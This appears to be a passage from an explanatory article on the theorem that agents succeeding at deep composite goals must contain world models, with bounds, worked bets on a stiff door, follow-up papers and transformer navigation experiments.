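The simplest goals require the agent to reach a state or take an action, either immediately or eventually. A composite goal chains these simple goals together as sub-goals and can include alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The goal's depth n is the number of sub-goals in its longest alternative. Finding and alerting the engineer counts as one sub-goal, even if it takes an hour.

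The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 54% of the time. Like skill, this measure accounts for how hard the goal is. Even a perfect robot would open the stiff door on five pushes in a row only 0.24% of the time, so a robot with that success rate would be doing as well as possible.

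### The bound

Suppose an agent's failure rate is at most δ for every composite goal up to depth n, where n is at least 2. Anyone who knows which actions the agent would choose can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The table gives this limit for P = 0.5.

| Goal depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.9 |
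|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.24 |
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

When the true probability is 0.5, no estimate can be wrong by more than 0.5, so the error limits at depth 2 rule out no estimates. The limits are tighter at greater depths. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must have a fairly accurate model if it does so at depth 1,001.

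### How a bet reveals a probability

The proof gives the agent a goal that works like a bet. Suppose the robot will push the stiff door ten times, starting with it closed each time. It must either press a red button first and then open the door at most k times, or press a blue button first and then open it more than k times. The goal has a depth of 21, with one sub-goal for the button and two for each push, since the robot has to return to the closed door and then get the required result.

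| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Blue |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Blue |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Red |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red |

The best possible agent switches from blue to red at k = 3. An observer who didn't know how stiff the door was could infer from this switch that P lies between about 0.26 and 0.35. The observer needs only the agent's first move in each bet and can repeat the procedure for each of the other transitions.

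An imperfect agent can choose the worse bet only when the two bets' chances of success are close enough. With δ = 0.1, the worse bet must be at least 90% as likely to succeed as the better one, which never happens in this table. With δ = 0.5, the agent could choose wrongly at k = 2 or k = 3. It might therefore switch at any k from 2 to 4, and the estimate of P could range from 0.2 to 0.4.

Deeper goals allow more pushes, which makes the estimate more precise. The number of openings typically varies by about 1.4 over ten pushes, or 14% of the pushes, and by about 14 over a thousand, or 1.4%.

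### Why immediate goals reveal less

Richens and colleagues also proved that success on immediate goals alone does not imply such a model. Even if an agent is optimal for every single-step goal, its choices give no bounds on any individual transition probability. A robot choosing between two doors needs only to identify the one more likely to open, so it would make the same choice whether the chances were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

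The general proof deals with worlds in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so an observer can't use the agent's choices to rule out any value of those probabilities.

The agent's choices still contain some information, because they rank the actions. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much an observer learns from a policy that is optimal for a single reward function. If the observer starts out knowing nothing about the transition probabilities, the answer in bits is

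$$\text{number of states} \times \log_2(\text{number of actions})$$

In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits of information about 1,900 independent probabilities. The amount is the same whether the agent maximises its reward over a few steps or indefinitely, so for a single objective of this kind, a longer time horizon doesn't let an observer infer more. The evidence in the theorem of Richens and colleagues comes from success on many different deep goals.

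Harwood and colleagues consider that family of goals unnatural, and few people would ask an agent to open a door at most three times in ten. But the proof needs only a small set of such goals, and other sets of tasks might work as well.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration. The researchers then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices, using a simpler set of bets than the proof does. The table gives the average error.

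| Depth of the bets | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions, but the method still worked. The researchers measured the greatest depth at which each agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%. The error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that depth, the same rate as in the bound, so an agent with four times the depth had about half the error.

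Making the bets deeper than about 100 hardly helped, probably because the agents' knowledge was imperfect and deeper bets can only reveal that knowledge, including its mistakes, more precisely.

The agents in this experiment built explicit world models from their exploration and used them for planning. The results show that an observer can recover such a model from an agent's choices alone, but they don't show that agents trained without an explicit model develop one.

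### What success leaves open

The theorem assumes a finite world with fixed probabilities, in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. Many real tasks don't meet the last condition because some actions can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

An agent could also do well on long goals while knowing almost nothing about unusual accidents. If P is 0.01, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the estimate can be wrong by 0.015, so the agent may treat a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.001 would require a depth of about 22,000.

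Checking that an agent meets the conditions is also hard. Since δ is relative to the best possible agent, an evaluator has to know how well that agent would do, which usually means already knowing the transition probabilities. This is feasible in a simulator but rarely on the open internet.

Even when its conditions hold, the theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues make clear that it does not show whether the agent uses a model to plan. A huge table listing the right first move for every bet would also meet those conditions.

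An agent with an accurate world model can still rely on a shortcut. For example, if a factory's warning light always comes on at the same moment as a fault, an agent that watches only the light can plan perfectly, and its choices will reflect the right probabilities. But it will fail once someone disconnects the light. Richens and colleagues point out that transition probabilities generally don't determine which of two simultaneous changes caused the other, so an agent can be optimal for every goal in one environment without knowing which caused which. The theorem can't rule out such a shortcut because it assumes that conditions stay the same.

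### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to worlds they can't fully see. The error still shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the depth. But δ must now be below 0.5, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent while knowing nothing about the door.

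The result for hidden states is less useful than it sounds, because the goals still refer to the true state of the world and an agent can achieve one without realising it. These bets have no time limit, so wandering at random after the first move is as good as any other strategy, and the agent needs knowledge only to choose the bet. The result could fail if the goals referred to what the agent observes. For example, in a world where every state looks the same, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know any of the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that penalising slow agents might also make the result fail.

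A separate theorem in the paper again covers agents that don't randomise and can see everything, but it uses simpler bets, such as one success against several failures in a row. For the stiff door, the probability is 0.30 for one opening, 0.34 for three failures in a row and 0.24 for four. The best possible agent would therefore bet on three failures over one opening, but on one opening over four failures. These two choices place P between 0.28 and 0.32, a narrower range than the ten-push bets gave, with a depth of only nine. With these simpler goals, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than in the original theorem.

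### Agents that know only parts of their world

The original theorem requires a single failure rate for the whole family of goals, but real agents are good at some things and bad at others. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement. It allows the agent to do badly on some tasks and considers only actions that reliably have their intended effect, such as picking up a block within reach. An agent that is competent at most deep tasks must then have an accurate model of those actions, but not necessarily of the rest of the world.

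The proof assumes that an agent's failures on different tasks are independent. An agent that relies on a shortcut would probably violate this assumption, because it tends to fail on all the tasks where the shortcut's cue is misleading.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that a single failure rate is unrealistic for very deep goals. They considered agents that choose each action from the current state and the goal alone, without randomising. For any failure rate short of complete failure, a non-optimal agent of this kind will exceed it on some sufficiently deep goal, because small shortfalls on single sub-goals compound. The low errors at great depth in the original bound may therefore describe agents that can't exist.

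Their alternative is to certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, their error bound at depth 101 is about 0.04, roughly half the original bound, but greater depth can't lower it below about 0.03 because part of it depends only on δ. The method also needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, as a reference, so evaluators can use it to check whether an agent knows something they already know, but not to discover what the agent knows about a world unfamiliar to them.

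Lu and colleagues demonstrated this in a maze with 625 positions. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agents usually found a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agents often got stuck in loops. These agents also planned with explicit models, so the experiment shows that certification can find the gaps in a known model.

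### Why failure is weaker evidence

Success on a varied family of deep goals rules out strategies that ignore the relevant probabilities, such as always taking the same route or copying the next step without regard to the goal. Failure doesn't show that an agent lacks a good world model, because an agent may know its world well and still plan badly, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. Lu and colleagues add that, outside the certified transitions, they can't tell whether poor performance comes from bad planning or a wrong model. They also prove that an observer can always explain a failing agent's choices by positing a false world in which those choices would be competent.

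Work on navigation shows how hard failure is to interpret. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested transformers that generate driving routes. One was very good at finding shortest paths, although the researchers' tests indicated that its world model was incoherent. Performance fell when they forced detours by replacing some of the models' chosen turns with other valid ones. Training also mattered, since a model trained on random walks handled detours better than those trained on shortest paths.

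*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports a severe version of the detour test. At each step, the test had a 75% chance of forcing the model to take the legal move it had assigned the lowest probability, as long as the destination remained reachable. Over 10,000 rides, the model stopped at the destination 63.6% of the time, made an illegal move 25.6% of the time and stopped somewhere else 10.8% of the time.

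The researchers traced these failures to weak or noisy internal records of the model's current position, and the model could recover when they edited those records. It had apparently learned the street map but lost track of where it was. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's star-graph experiments, by contrast, failure came from a shortcut. In both cases, researchers had to intervene in the model or its inputs to find the cause, because the failure rate alone was compatible with either explanation.
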